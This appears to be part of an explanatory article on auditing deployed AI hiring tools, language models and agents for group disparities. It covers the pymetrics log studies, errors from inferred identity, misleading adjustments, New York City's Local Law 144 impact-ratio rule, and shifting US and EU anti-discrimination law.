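*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports Bana's example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose such a model recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse work, but 40% and 60% for finance. If half of each group applies for each job, the overall rate is 55% for both groups, but in finance the rate for Black applicants is only 0.67 times the rate for white applicants.

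The logs also show that some applicants were rejected repeatedly, which an experiment that scores each applicant once would miss. The company kept game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation, a higher share than independent decisions would produce.

It is harder to tell from the logs why the groups' scores differed. The games didn't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier. The study had no matched pairs, so the groups may have differed in how they played. It covers recommendations, not hiring decisions, and some employers divided the scores into finer categories than a single cutoff at 0.5 would give.

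Replaying logged inputs combines some advantages of both methods. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a sample of past applicants through 495 classifiers, including ones for jobs they had never applied for. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results would have received at least 52 recommendations. An auditor of a language model could rerun logged prompts with the names swapped, if the provider still offers the same version. But replaying single calls misses feedback from earlier calls, because Jamal's fifth prompt, for example, contains four failures that would remain if only the name were changed.

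### How logs can mislead

Missing identity data is the most common obstacle. Race was missing for about 60% of the pymetrics applicants, and the researchers didn't try to guess it. They think they probably undercounted the affected jobs, because they had to leave out jobs where too few applicants had stated their race. People who state their race may also differ from people who don't.

An auditor could infer identity from names or addresses, but errors distort the result. Suppose that two groups are equally large and that the inference puts a share $e$ of each group in the other, regardless of their timeouts. Then

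$$\text{measured gap}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gap}$$

If 20% of people are placed in the wrong group, a gap of 1.5 seconds is measured as 0.9, and the audit needs nearly 700 draws per group instead of 250. Inferring race from names can also overstate the gap if the agent responds to names. For example, if a Black customer named Logan gets the longer timeout because of his name and the auditor counts him as white, the audit measures the gap between names, which is wider than the gap between races.

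People's circumstances also differ. An agent might give everyone 40 seconds for a large download and 20 for a small one. If large downloads make up 60% of one group's requests and 40% of the other's, the groups get 32 and 28 seconds on average, even though the agent ignores identity. Comparing downloads of the same size correctly removes this gap.

The same adjustment can also hide discrimination. Suppose the agent gives 20 seconds to customers whom the program has flagged as unreliable and 30 to everyone else, and that the flag applies to 60% of one group and 20% of the other. The groups average 24 and 28 seconds, but there is no gap among flagged customers or among unflagged ones. If the flags reflect poor connections, the adjusted figure is fairer. But if customers were flagged because earlier timeouts were too short, as Jamal might be, then the flag is itself a result of bias, and adjusting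 for it hides the harm the auditor is looking for. Adjusting for previous pay causes the same problem in a salary audit. It is safer to adjust only for facts the system could not have influenced, such as the size of a file, and to report the gap both with and without any doubtful adjustment.

Logs also leave out people who have given up on the service. Suppose all 100 customers in one group get 35 seconds, while in the other group 60 customers get 35 and 40 get 20. The gap between the two averages is 6 seconds. If 30 of those 40 cancel their accounts, the gap in the next month's log is only 2.1 seconds, although the agent hasn't changed. The auditor should therefore follow everyone who was a customer at the start.

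### The missing audit of language models in use

Research on language models has come close to this kind of audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models rate real applications for teaching jobs in a large school district. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, reports that comparing groups of real applicants gave results too imprecise for strong conclusions. The results were clearer when the researchers changed only the names and pronouns: 11 models rated women and minorities slightly higher than white men. The models produced these ratings in an experiment rather than in actual hiring. OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT replayed real users' requests, but it graded the text of the answers instead of comparing quantities.

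Searches for field audits from 2025 and 2026 found none that compares the values a deployed language-model controller sets for people of different identities, and no comparable audit of a deployed pricing system or software agent. One reason is probably limited access to data. Bommasani and colleagues describe themselves as the only group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms independently at scale, and they needed an agreement with the company to do it. A company that runs a controller already has the logs, so it could do such an audit itself.

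### New York City's rule for scores

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies how auditors must measure gaps between groups in a continuous score. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

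For two equally large groups with normally distributed scores and the same standard deviation, the median lies halfway between the two averages. If the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\Phi(-d/2)}{\Phi(d/2)}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The ratio is exactly 0.8 when the higher group's scoring rate is 55.6% and the lower group's is 44.4%. This happens when $d/2$ is 0.14, so any gap below about 0.28 standard deviations keeps the ratio above four fifths. On a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gap of 2.8 points.

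The rule sets no pass mark. In its invented example of "culture fit" scores, white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, and the rule doesn't describe either as a failure. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guide to the law, confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action based on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the department will generally enforce more aggressively. Under this law, however, the department can only check that employers have done the audit and given the required notices.

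Using the median makes the test easy to apply to any scale, but few employers use the median as their cutoff. If a hiring tool took two points off the scores of one of two equal groups, the same reduction that raised refusals by a third in the earlier loan example, the impact ratio would be 0.85. But if the employer interviewed only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio of interview rates would be 0.66. The test also doesn't measure spread, so the impact ratio is still 1 when one group's scores vary much more than the other's around the same median.

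Language models add a difficulty because they tend to produce round numbers, so many applicants can get the same score. Suppose the median is 70. In one group, 30% of applicants score above 70 and 45% score exactly 70. In the other, 20% score above 70 and 50% score exactly 70. Only scores above the median count, so the ratio between the groups is 20% to 30%, or 0.67. If scores of exactly 70 counted as well, it would be 0.93. An auditor of such a tool should report the whole distribution of scores with the ratio.

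Small samples also make the ratio less reliable. With two groups of 100 people and no real difference between them, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 12% of the time. DCWP has set no standard of statistical significance. In its example, the Asian women's ratio of 0.33 depends on three people out of 12.

An audit under the law can also hide gaps by pooling data, as happened with the pymetrics scores. It can combine data from several employers, and DCWP doesn't require them to be hiring for the same type of job. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance doesn't distinguish between a ratio for each job and one for all jobs together. The guidance also bars auditors from inferring identity, so people who haven't stated theirs are only counted as unknown. The law covers the screening of candidates, so it would not normally apply to a model that sets a price or a timeout.

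### What federal and European law requires auditors to measure

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which the federal government is abandoning. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a Courthouse News report, describes a Justice Department opinion from June. According to the opinion, unequal effects alone should not make an employer liable, and a person who sues should have to show that the challenged practice caused the disparity and that another practice would serve the employer equally well with less harm.

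By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Enforcement is shrinking outside employment too. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit against similar cuts to the rules on credit.

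As a result, federal agencies give less weight to a ratio computed from logs and more to evidence of cause. An auditor can get such evidence about the model from a matched-pair experiment, and can record the number at each stage to see whether the model, the rounding or the cutoff produced the disparity. The ratios still matter, because the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts and private lawsuits continue. Dunham reports that the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, has ruled that the vendor can count as an employer under federal law.

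Identity data may also become scarcer. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* covers a July vote to propose that employers no longer have to report the demographics of their workforce. New York's rule takes its racial categories from those reports. If employers stop collecting the information, auditors will have more missing data.

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit on a gap either. It treats systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, and the text adopted in 2024 requires their developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to build in automatic logging. Under strict conditions, developers may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, which could help when identity data is missing. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk duties, but the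 European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. An agent that sets timeouts for an online shop would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so its operator would have to choose to keep the necessary logs.
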